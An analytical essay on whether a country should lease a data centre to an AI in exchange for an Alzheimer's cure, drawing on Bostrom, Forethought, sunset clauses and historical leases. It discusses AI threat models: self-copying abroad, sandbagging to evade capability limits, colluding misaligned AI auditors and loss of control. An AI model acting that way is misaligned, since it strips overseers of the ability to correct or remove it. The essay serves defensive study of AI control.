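American death certificates recorded 116,022 deaths from Alzheimer's disease in 2024, about 317 a day, according to the Alzheimer's Association's *Alzheimer's Disease Facts and Figures*. The true number is probably much higher, because people with severe dementia often die of pneumonia, and the certificate may not mention the dementia. A study that compared the death rates of people with and without Alzheimer's dementia attributed 500,000 deaths among Americans aged 75 and over to it in 2010. However, 15 to 30 per cent of people diagnosed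 with Alzheimer's have a different brain disease, which this cure might not treat.

About 7.4 million Americans aged 65 and over have Alzheimer's dementia. On average, someone who has it from age 70 to 80 spends 40 per cent of that decade in the severe stage. The Alzheimer's Association's *Facts and Figures* page projects that health and long-term care for people with all types of dementia will cost $409 billion in 2026.

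The harm from refusing depends on how long people would wait for another cure. If human researchers took ten more years to find one, refusing would lead to about 1.2 million recorded deaths in the United States at the 2024 rate. If they took two, it would lead to about 230,000. If the AI would have accepted a shorter lease with continuous audits, as in the earlier example, the delay might be only a few months of negotiation.

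### Surgery or Russian roulette?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that delaying advanced AI harms people now alive. He compares building a superintelligence to risky heart surgery, rather than to Russian roulette as some critics do, because people who refuse it will die anyway. About 170,000 people die every day.

Suppose people have 40 years left to live on average. If a superintelligence could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years left. But it has a chance *x* of killing everyone immediately. Building it increases life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means *x* must be below about 97 per cent. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be about 33 per cent.

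Waiting can still be worthwhile if safety research reduces the risk. Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay by Bostrom's formula is about nine years. If it removes nine-tenths a year, the best delay is less than two years. If it removes only a hundredth, the best choice is to go ahead at once, because people would lose more years of life by waiting than the research would save. Bostrom expects research to be most productive once the finished system exists, so he favours building it quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

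In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls this position accelerationist and finds it abhorrent in present circumstances. The calculation also leaves out everyone who might be born later, who would lose everything if humans went extinct. In a note introducing the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that an overall judgement would have to include other important factors, and that he left an analysis focused on reducing existential risk for future work.

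The limit of 97 per cent also depends on an enormous benefit, and a cure for one disease offers much less. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) counts 3,094,593 deaths from all causes in 2025, about 27 times the recorded deaths from Alzheimer's in 2024. If the cure gave ten more years to each person who would have died of Alzheimer's, the average person would gain about four and a half months. Bostrom's formula would then allow only a 0.9 per cent risk of killing everyone. If the disease causes four times as many deaths as death certificates show, the limit would be 3.6 per cent. A country could accept a higher risk of losing control than of killing everyone, since its people might still live long and comfortable lives. Even so, Bostrom's argument supports the lease much less strongly than it supports superintelligence.

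### Deals that people can make only early

A cure still works if it arrives late, but waiting too long makes deals that depend on shared uncertainty, such as insurance, impossible. In Forethought's main example, the United States and China each have a 50 per cent chance of gaining a decisive lead in AI. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. On average, each country would get about 5,000 units from this gamble, the same as from an even split. But suppose each country values every tenfold increase equally, which economists call logarithmic utility. On this scale, 10,000 units are worth 4 and 1 unit is worth 0, so the gamble is worth 2. A guaranteed 100 units would also be worth 2, so each country should much prefer a guaranteed 5,000 to the gamble.

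As the likely winner becomes clearer, the two countries have less to gain from a deal. The total gain in the table is 10,000 units minus the smallest guaranteed amounts the two sides would accept in place of their gambles.

| Leader's chance of winning | Guaranteed amount the leader would accept | Total gain from a deal | Would the leader accept an even split? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 9,800 | Yes |
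| 90% | 3,981 | 6,016 | Yes |
| 95% | 6,310 | 3,688 | No |
| 99% | 9,120 | 879 | No |

Suppose the odds are even today, and tomorrow's news will make one country a 90 per cent favourite. The gain will fall from 9,800 to 6,016 whichever country becomes the favourite, so both countries have a reason to sign today. Forethought shows that the gain can be expected to shrink over time even if one side is already ahead.

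The same reasoning could favour an early deal between people and an AI. An AI that doesn't know whether it will become powerful or be replaced by a newer model might offer to share resources in either case. People would gain from such a deal if they could hold the AI to it later, and they might not get the same offer once the AI knew it would become powerful.

### What if only the AI knows who will win?

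Forethought assumes that both sides agree on the odds. Suppose people and an AI face the same gamble, but the AI has worked out who will win. People offer an even split. If the AI expects to win, it refuses, and people are left with 1 unit. If it expects to lose, it accepts, and people get 5,000 units instead of the 10,000 they would have had without the deal.

Adverse selection therefore means that people's offer can only make them worse off, although the insurance policy would otherwise be a good one. The offer's average value to them is 1.85 on the logarithmic scale, equivalent to a guaranteed 71 units, while the gamble without any offer was worth 100.

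An early deal of this kind is therefore wise only if the AI is about as uncertain as people are. People could ask an honest AI whether it already knows the outcome, but they would struggle to check the answer. They may also have less time than they think, because the opportunity ends once the AI can predict the winner, even if people still can't.

### A simple rule for accepting

A country could accept an offer like the lease if the benefit is greater than the possible loss multiplied by its probability. If the cure is worth 1 unit and losing control would mean a loss of 50, the country should accept only if the chance of losing control is below 2 per cent.

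Nobody on the human side can vouch for that probability, because the AI foresees more than they do. If 149 similar deals had all gone well, the country could be 95 per cent confident that the probability was below 2 per cent, but nobody has made such a deal. One expert might estimate 0.5 per cent and another 5 per cent, and the rule would then give opposite answers. Officials also have to consider why the AI chose these terms. Suppose 1 per cent of possible leases would lead to a loss of control, and the AI is five times as likely to propose one of those as any other. The chance of losing control under a lease it proposes is then 4.8 per cent, so the country should refuse.

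The estimate of 50 is just as uncertain. Officials can always imagine a loss large enough to justify refusing a deal. If they always refused for that reason, they would turn down many deals that would have saved patients.

The rule is easier to apply if the country can limit its losses. If it could take back most of what it gave up, so that it could lose at most 5 units, it could accept up to a 20 per cent chance of loss. Officials who can't tell a 1 per cent risk from a 4 per cent one may still be confident that the risk is below 20 per cent. The case for accepting is therefore strongest when people can test the benefit and check for themselves that the loss is limited.

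### What if another country accepts?

Refusing may not be safe, though the rule assumes it is. If the AI gets a data centre in another country and later gains control well beyond that country's borders, the country that refused could lose control too, without getting the cure.

Even if every government has good intentions, one may well accept a bad offer. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers several decision-makers who can each take an action that affects everyone. If *N* of them judge a harmful offer independently, and each has a probability *p* of wrongly accepting it, the chance that at least one accepts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If each government has a 10 per cent chance of making this mistake, the chance that at least one does is 65 per cent for ten governments and 88 per cent for twenty.

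Bostrom and colleagues call this the *unilateralist's curse*. The outcome depends on whoever is most optimistic, even if everyone else is right. Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, to do it in 1859. He reportedly said that a few rabbits could do little harm, but they became a major pest. An AI could make this problem worse by approaching the most optimistic government first.

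Expecting others to accept also weakens a country's reasons to refuse. Suppose the cure is worth 1 to each country that signs. If any of ten countries signs, there is a 5 per cent chance that all ten lose 50, and further signatures don't increase that risk. A country that signs alone gains 1 and loses 2.5 on average, so it should refuse if it is sure the others will. But if each of the other nine has a 10 per cent chance of signing, the chance that they all refuse is only 39 per cent. Signing then adds 0.97 to the country's average loss, which is less than the 1 it gains from the cure. If all ten governments reason this way and sign, each ends up 1.5 worse off on average than if they had all refused.

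*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) concludes that humanity as a whole could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent from advanced AI, but that rational selfish actors would accept a larger one. It warns that spreading safety techniques may therefore not always reduce the overall danger.

Acting alone can also be good for everyone. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their case for conformity. If only the country that signs can be harmed, the others can safely refuse and learn from its experience. They might also get the drug sooner because one government took the risk.

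### What would a joint refusal require?

Governments could reduce the problem without talking to each other. Before signing, each could suppose that all the others had studied the same offer and refused, then ask whether it still trusted its own judgement. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much caution this requires in a model where both the true value of an action and people's errors in judging it typically vary by about 1 unit. Someone deciding alone should act if they estimate the value to be above 0, but if any of four people could act, each should do so only if their own estimate is above 1.

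Governments could also decide as a group. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, sum up this approach as "comply in action, defy in thought". If each of ten governments had a 10 per cent chance of accepting a harmful offer, a majority would accept only about one in 6,800 such offers. Requiring all ten to agree would be safer still, but if each also had a 10 per cent chance of refusing a good offer, at least one would block it 65 per cent of the time. These figures assume independent mistakes. If all ten relied on the same AI adviser and always made the same mistakes, a majority vote would be no safer than leaving the decision to one of them.

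A joint refusal would also need enforcement. Forethought suggests that an agreement between great powers could last if each can see what the others are doing, no single breach is decisive, and all care enough about future cooperation. Inspectors could find a large data centre, but they might not notice that a government had relaxed its audits. Governments would therefore have to tell each other about the offers they received. Even that might not be enough if a single lease gave the AI so much power that it no longer needed anyone else's agreement.

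Some countries would give up more than others by refusing. Bostrom points out that old and sick people have the most to lose from delay. In the ten-country example, a country with many elderly patients might value the cure at 3, so it would sign even if it were sure that the others would refuse. The others would have to offer it at least 0.5 to change its mind. That is much less than they would lose if it signed, which is an average of 2.5 for each of the nine.

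Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause in AI development could move the work to less cooperative states, require a powerful system of enforcement, or turn into a permanent ban. A joint refusal of every offer from an AI would carry similar risks. The ten governments could instead agree to refuse only the term that limits audits to once a year. Each could still lease out a building in return for the cure, but the AI couldn't get lighter supervision by threatening to go to another country in the group.

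## Which terms keep a deal reversible?

Governments that refuse only to give up the yearly audits would still be able to notice trouble while they can end the lease. Noticing it is useful only if they can then get out, and a contract can include several terms meant to make that possible. These terms slow the AI down or give it less, so a ministry needs some idea of what a way out is worth.

### What is an exit worth?

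Two papers from 1974 found that planners who compare only average costs and benefits will go ahead with irreversible projects too often, because they ignore the option value of waiting until they know more. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, considered whether to develop a natural area that nobody could restore afterwards. *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, by Claude Henry, studied irreversible projects more generally.

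Suppose a deal pays people 10 in each of two periods. The deal has a 30 per cent chance of being bad, in which case it costs them 50 in the second period if it is still in force.

| What people do | Calculation | Worth |
|---|---|---|
| Accept for good | 10 + 10 − 0.3 × 50 | 5 |
| Wait one period, learn the truth, then accept only a good deal | 0.7 × 10 | 7 |
| Accept now, learn the truth, leave a bad deal without fail | 10 + 0.7 × 10 | 17 |
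| The same, but the exit works only half the time | 17 − 0.3 × 0.5 × 40 | 11 |
| Accept now, learn nothing, let the deal expire | 10 | 10 |
| Accept now, learn nothing, renew by habit | 10 + 10 − 0.3 × 50 | 5 |

(A failed exit costs 40 and not 50 because the deal still pays its 10.)

A planner who goes by averages would accept the deal permanently, since 5 is better than nothing. Waiting is better than accepting permanently, but a deal with a guaranteed exit is worth more than twice as much as waiting, because people also get the first period's benefit. If the exit works only with probability *q*, the deal is worth 5 + 12*q*, which beats waiting whenever *q* is above one in six.

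That argument for signing assumes that people learn the truth before the second period. With the lease they might not, because a loss of control shows up late. If they don't, an exit that somebody has to decide to use is worth nothing, and only automatic expiry helps. Expiry is better here because the second period loses 5 on average, but if the chance of a bad deal were below 20 per cent, letting the deal expire would, on average, give up a benefit.

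### Can the country actually take it back?

A concession is *practically reversible* if people can actually take it back, regardless of the contract's terms. The lease might let the country evict the AI at thirty days' notice, but that right is of little use if the hospitals can't run for thirty days without the AI.

People may have lost the skills they need to reverse a deal. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on experienced doctors at Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. When working without AI, these doctors found growths in 28.4 per cent of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed to the drop. Whole organizations also lose skills. The United States once spent years and tens of millions of dollars relearning how to make Fogbank,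 a secret material in its nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records and most of the people who knew the process had left.

Dependence on the service can be a problem even if everyone keeps their skills. Patients would still need the drug the day after an eviction, and a country with excellent chemists but no factory couldn't supply it.

Some concessions can't be reversed. People can revoke an AI's access to their files, but they can't take back what it has already learned from them. If the AI has copied itself to machines abroad, a search that finds no copies is only weak evidence that none remain.

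The AI may also have grown too strong to remove. Mohseni recommends monitoring how much AI systems still depend on people for labour, chips and electricity, as well as how capable they are. A ministry could do this on a small scale by asking each year what the AI would lose if the country switched it off.

Officials can test most of this before the lease ends.

| Concession | What might prevent its return | Test | Result that should worry officials |
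|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre | Public services that need the AI | Shut down the AI's machines for a week, warning the hospitals but not the AI | A service fails, or the AI's work elsewhere carries on as before |
| Budget | Contracts that outlast the lease | Freeze spending for a month and list what still falls due | An essential supplier stops work |
| Network access | Copies, and people or firms abroad who work for the AI | Cut the connection for two days and look for activity on its behalf | Any activity at all |
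| Oversight | Auditors who have left or can't follow the records | Go back to continuous audits for a month and plant a fault in the records | The auditors miss it |

Officials learn more from a failed test than from a passed one, because a hospital might cope for a week by postponing operations that it couldn't postpone for a year. The network test is the weakest, since copies of the AI could stay idle for two days, so network access is the concession a country should be slowest to grant.

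### Do expiry dates end anything?

A deal with a sunset clause ends unless people renew it, so ending it doesn't require them to notice a problem or agree about it. The US Congress has repeatedly put sunset clauses in surveillance laws.

After the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave investigators new powers in the USA PATRIOT Act and set 16 sections to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. It repeatedly extended the other two, along with a related power from 2004, sometimes for only a few weeks (Liu, 2021, *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*).

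The 2015 extension, by contrast, came two years after the press revealed that the National Security Agency was using one of the powers to collect telephone records in bulk. All three powers lapsed for a day before Congress renewed them with new limits. They expired in March 2020, and Congress had not revived them when Liu wrote a year later. Investigators could still use them in cases that began before they expired.

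Congress voted for all the earlier extensions before the public knew about the bulk collection. An expiry date forces a vote, but people have to find out what has gone wrong some other way. Before the 2015 vote, they found out from a leak. The date still mattered, because critics could use it to demand changes in return for renewal. A ministry that reviews the lease in year five would also need new information, or it would be repeating its year-one decision.

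### A law that expired while the surveillance continued

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which dates from 2008, let American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate court order for each target. Congress has always given it an expiry date, according to NEPM's *Why Congress is fighting over a central tool of American surveillance* (2026), but its use still grew. Privacy campaigners quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Divided Over Renewal of U.S. Surveillance Program as Deadline Nears* (2026) say that agencies increasingly used a temporary power meant for counterterrorism against drugs and cyberattacks.

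In June 2026 the House of Representatives rejected a short extension of the law by 218 votes to 198, and the law lapsed the next day, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*.

The surveillance continued after Section 702 lapsed because a secret court had approved another year of it in March. Such orders stay in force until they expire, even if the law behind them has gone, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), so agencies can keep collecting until 17 March 2027. In November the director of national intelligence testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*.

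This was a failure for anyone who expected the expiry date to end the surveillance. But the nine extra months also made it easier for Congress to say no. Supporters had long warned that a lapse would be dangerous. In CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring*, a Republican who voted against the extension calls such warnings "scare tactics", because the programme wasn't about to shut down. Legislators also had a fallback. If Congress passes nothing, agencies will generally need a court order for each target after March 2027, as they did under the original 1978 law.

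A country could copy this arrangement but reverse who benefits. The AI's network access would end the day the lease expired, but the drug supply would continue for two more years. Otherwise, as Romer and Rosenthal's model implies, the AI could ask for a lot in return for renewing the lease.

The agencies also had an advantage in the debate over renewal because the government controlled the evidence. The March ruling reportedly criticized search filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the required approvals. The government was supposed to publish the ruling or a summary by 13 September, but IBTimes UK reports that it still had not done so in late October, while it was seeking renewal.

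The two sides then disagreed about timing. Baratta (2026) writes in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that the Democrats had won a new majority that was likely to reform the programme, and that supporters wanted to extend it first by adding it to the yearly defence bill. Reform groups objected that legislators would then get no separate vote on requiring warrants. Jim Himes, a senior Democrat who wanted a quick renewal, warned officials that the new Congress would pass "a very different 702". By 18 November nobody had settled whether the defence bill would include the extension, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

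### Who is stronger when the term ends?

Forethought warns that when any fixed-term agreement is renegotiated, the new terms will favor whichever side is more powerful at that point. Both sides may also race to improve their positions before the renegotiation, which could wreck the original deal. The dispute over Section 702 is a mild case, since supporters were trying to vote before the other side grew stronger.

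The lease of Hong Kong's New Territories shows the same thing on a larger scale. China, which had recently lost a war with Japan, leased the territory to Britain in 1898 for 99 years. It came to make up about nine-tenths of Hong Kong's land. China had already ceded the rest permanently, so on paper Britain had to return only the leased part in 1997.

When Britain and China began to negotiate over Hong Kong in 1982, China was strong enough to take the colony by force, and it supplied much of the colony's water. The city had also spread across the boundary between the ceded and leased land, so the ceded part could hardly function without the leased part. In 1984 Britain agreed to give back both parts. China got back more than it had leased out because it had become much stronger than Britain.

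In return, China promised to leave Hong Kong's way of life unchanged for fifty years. Britain could not enforce this promise after 1997, and in 2021 the British government declared China in continuing breach of the agreement. The people of Hong Kong, who had the most to lose, had no separate representation at the talks.

A country that leases a data centre to an AI is the weaker party granting a lease, as China was in 1898. China regained its strength over the next 84 years for reasons that had little to do with the lease. An AI might use the data centre to grow stronger itself, and the country would then negotiate the renewal from a worse position than when it signed.

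The Antarctic Treaty, which twelve countries signed in 1959, avoided much of this problem. Seven of them claimed parts of the continent. Forethought suggests that allowing for a review after 30 years may have made the treaty possible, because the signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would turn out to be. Since 1991, any country with a vote under the treaty has been able to demand a review conference, but none has done so. The voting countries also signed an agreement in 1991 that banned mining.

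In 1991 the Soviet Union was falling apart, so the balance of power between the two strongest signatories had changed enormously. This made little difference in Antarctica, probably because of the treaty's terms. Nothing a country did there while the treaty was in force could strengthen its territorial claim, so a country that built ten research stations had no better legal claim at the review than a country that built one. The treaty banned military bases and let the parties inspect one another's stations at any time. Antarctica was also remote and expensive to exploit, so nobody had a strong reason to break the rules.

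The equivalent for the lease would be a rule barring the AI from using anything it gets from the deal to make itself harder to remove. For example, it couldn't spend the budget on compute elsewhere or sign contracts that made it the grid's main customer. Such a rule would better protect the country's ability to remove the AI in year ten than the expiry date alone.

### Granting a little at a time

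Under *staged commitment*, people grant concessions in steps, and each step depends on checks of the one before. The country could lease a quarter of the building for two years, then half, then all of it. Forethought proposes something similar for great powers, with a first agreement that covers only resources likely to be useful within, say, 20 years.

Staging limits what people can lose before they have learned anything, but it can fail even if every check is done honestly. Some effects appear only at scale. An AI that uses 1 per cent of a country's electricity has no influence over the grid, and officials who watched it for years would learn nothing about what happens at 30 per cent. Checks can also measure the wrong thing, such as whether the drug arrived on time. And the weaker state in Fearon's model loses its territory through just such a series of small steps, so the country should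 work out in advance which step it couldn't reverse and take that one last.

What the checks measure also affects how the AI behaves. Mohseni advises against a rule that halts an AI just for becoming too capable, because that gives every capable AI a reason to hide what it can do. A better check would measure how well the country manages without the AI, which the AI can't hide by underperforming.

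Another difficulty is that developers often replace their models, so the AI operating under a deal in year six may not be the one that passed the checks in year two. Mohseni models versions of an AI that spread in proportion to the resources they keep. Suppose aligned versions leave 30 per cent of resources to people, and misaligned versions leave nothing. Suppose also that auditors catch three-quarters of the misaligned versions and take away 80 per cent of their resources, an average penalty of 60 per cent. Misaligned versions then die out, because the penalty exceeds the 30 per cent they gain by leaving people nothing.

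But if the auditors are AIs from the same population, and the misaligned ones don't report each other, the auditors catch a smaller share of misaligned versions as those versions spread. With these numbers, once misaligned versions make up more than half of the population, the penalty no longer outweighs their advantage and they take over. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they monitor, which would rule out a ministry using the tenant's sister models as auditors.

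### Caps on how much anyone can concede

Forethought thinks a cap may be more robust than other safeguards. If nobody may stake more than, say, 10 per cent of their eventual claim on future resources, they can lose no more than that, even through a terrible decision. The cap would work even when people can't understand the deal.

The cap has to apply to the total each person sells, because someone who sold 10 per cent of what they had left in each of ten deals would keep only 35 per cent. The buyer's holdings also need a cap. If every household in a country sold 10 per cent of its resources to the same AI, nobody would have broken the rule, but the AI would own a tenth of everything and probably far more than anyone else. Forethought mentions both a limit on what each person may trade and a limit on what anyone may own, and the second is more important for the lease.

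A cap on what the country hands over also doesn't stop the AI from growing afterwards. If the AI starts with 5 per cent of the country's compute and its capacity grows 1 per cent a month faster than everybody else's, it will have almost 15 per cent after ten years. Officials would have to keep measuring its share, and they would need its cooperation. A cap works for chips and money but not for influence, the concession that matters most, because nobody has a unit for measuring it.

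### Could a judge cancel the deal later?

People might understand the lease better in year eight than when they signed it. Forethought suggests that the parties could agree to cancel their deal if a particular future AI model decides it was poorly conceived. Courts already release people from a few kinds of contract, but usually not for poor judgement alone, and this arrangement could release people in many more cases.

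The judge would have to separate a mistake from bad luck. Someone who insures a house that never burns down has lost money but made no mistake. Forethought's test is whether a party seriously misjudged the terms given what was knowable at the time. When the AI can foresee more than people can, the result depends on whose knowledge counts. The ministry may have judged the lease as well as any human could, so by a human standard it made no mistake and the lease stands. The same lease could be void if the standard is what the AI knew. A country that wants this protection should therefore write into the contract that the AI's knowledge is the standard.

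The deal could also make it easier to establish what the AI knew. On the day of signing, the AI could write down its forecast of how much control the country will have in year ten and give a sealed copy to the judge. If the judge later found that the AI had expected a serious loss and hadn't said so plainly, the country could leave and collect compensation. Knowing this, the AI would have a reason to warn the country before signing. The judge would still need to understand the forecast.

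Enforcement is harder. Mohseni points out that once people have lost their leverage, a law can bind an AI only if another AI enforces it or the AI's own design makes it comply. Either way, people depend on an AI's alignment, which they had hoped the contract would make unnecessary. The judge could also order the AI out of the building and award the country a large sum, but couldn't recall copies or restore a research group that had closed six years earlier.

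Two other safeguards that Forethought discusses suit the lease less well. The first would let people make such deals only if they passed a rigorous test of understanding. Ministry lawyers would pass a test on the text of the lease but be no safer for it, while probably nobody would pass a test on the consequences, which would make it a ban in effect. The second would restrict what the buyer does with the resources, for example by reserving the chips for medical research. Officials would then need good audits to tell medical research from other computing.

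### Keeping people who can do the work

A human fallback, such as a hospital department that can still work without the AI, raises the chance that an exit will succeed. In the two-period example, each extra 10 percentage points of that chance is worth 1.2, so raising it from 50 to 90 per cent would be worth 4.8, almost half of the deal's payoff in one period. A country could therefore justify spending a lot on a fallback.

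Governments will be tempted to spend much less, because the fallback goes unused in most years. Its staff may also lose skill without practice. In 2013 the American aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, because pilots don't maintain their manual skills by constantly using automatic systems. The staff of a lease's fallback would need real work too. For instance, some hospitals could always run without the AI, which would also let the country roughly compare their results with those of hospitals that use it.

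A fallback that works today might not be good enough later. If the AI made hospitals twice as efficient and people came to expect that, going back to the old system would be possible but very unpopular. Voters might treat the return as a disaster even though they had lived with the old system ten years earlier.

### Getting the cure before handing over the keys

The country could also insist on receiving the benefit first. If the AI supplied the drug's formula and manufacturing method before it moved in, local chemists could make the drug, and ending the lease would no longer threaten anyone's treatment. The order matters much less when the benefit is a service, such as running the railways, because a service stops when the provider leaves.

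The AI would then bear the risk, because the country might take the cure and refuse to hand over the building. An AI that expected this would refuse to go first. A neutral third party could hold the cure's formula and release it once the building was ready, while the country kept the right to withhold network access. This works for things that already exist, but Forethought notes that nobody can deposit wealth they don't have yet. The AI likewise couldn't deposit a cure it had only promised to look for.

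### The lease with better terms

A ministry that used all of these terms might offer the AI something like this.

| Original lease | Rewritten lease | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years | Two years at a time. It ends unless parliament renews each clause in a separate vote | Parliament renews out of habit |
| The whole data centre | A quarter of it, and more only after a successful week-long shutdown | Effects that appear only at full size |
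| A budget that the AI spends itself | Officials pay approved bills, and no contract outlasts the current stage | Officials approve bills that they don't understand |
| Open network access | Staff bring in copies of the medical literature and send out laboratory orders | An order does something that the staff can't recognize |
| Yearly audits | Continuous audits by people and unrelated AIs, with payment to the AI for the delay | The auditors fall behind as the AI improves |
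| The AI makes the drug | The formula and method come first, and a local factory makes the drug | The country comes to depend on the next cure |
| No limit on growth | A cap on all the compute the AI controls, at home or abroad | Hidden capacity |
| No way to cancel | A sealed forecast, a judge, and compensation that a third party already holds | A judge who can't understand the forecast |

The AI might reject these terms, and patients would then wait longer for a cure. If it accepts, it will probably work more slowly. Suppose the terms reduce the benefit in the two-period example from 10 to 8 but make the exit 90 per cent reliable. The deal is worth 12.3, compared with 5 for the original deal without an exit. On these made-up figures, the safer terms are worth the delay.

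There would still be a 3 per cent chance that the deal turned out badly and people couldn't leave. It would be worse if the ministry were wrong about the 90 per cent. If the exit works only one time in ten, the deal is worth 2.3, while waiting is worth 5.6 with the smaller benefit. Terms that look protective could therefore leave a country worse off, by persuading it to sign a deal it would otherwise have put off.

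The shutdown tests are the main defence against that mistake, but they cover only the services officials have thought of. They also work only if the government is willing to act on the results. If a test failed in year four, ministers would have to interrupt a search for cures that was going well, and they would have no actual harm to point to when they explained this to patients waiting for a cure.
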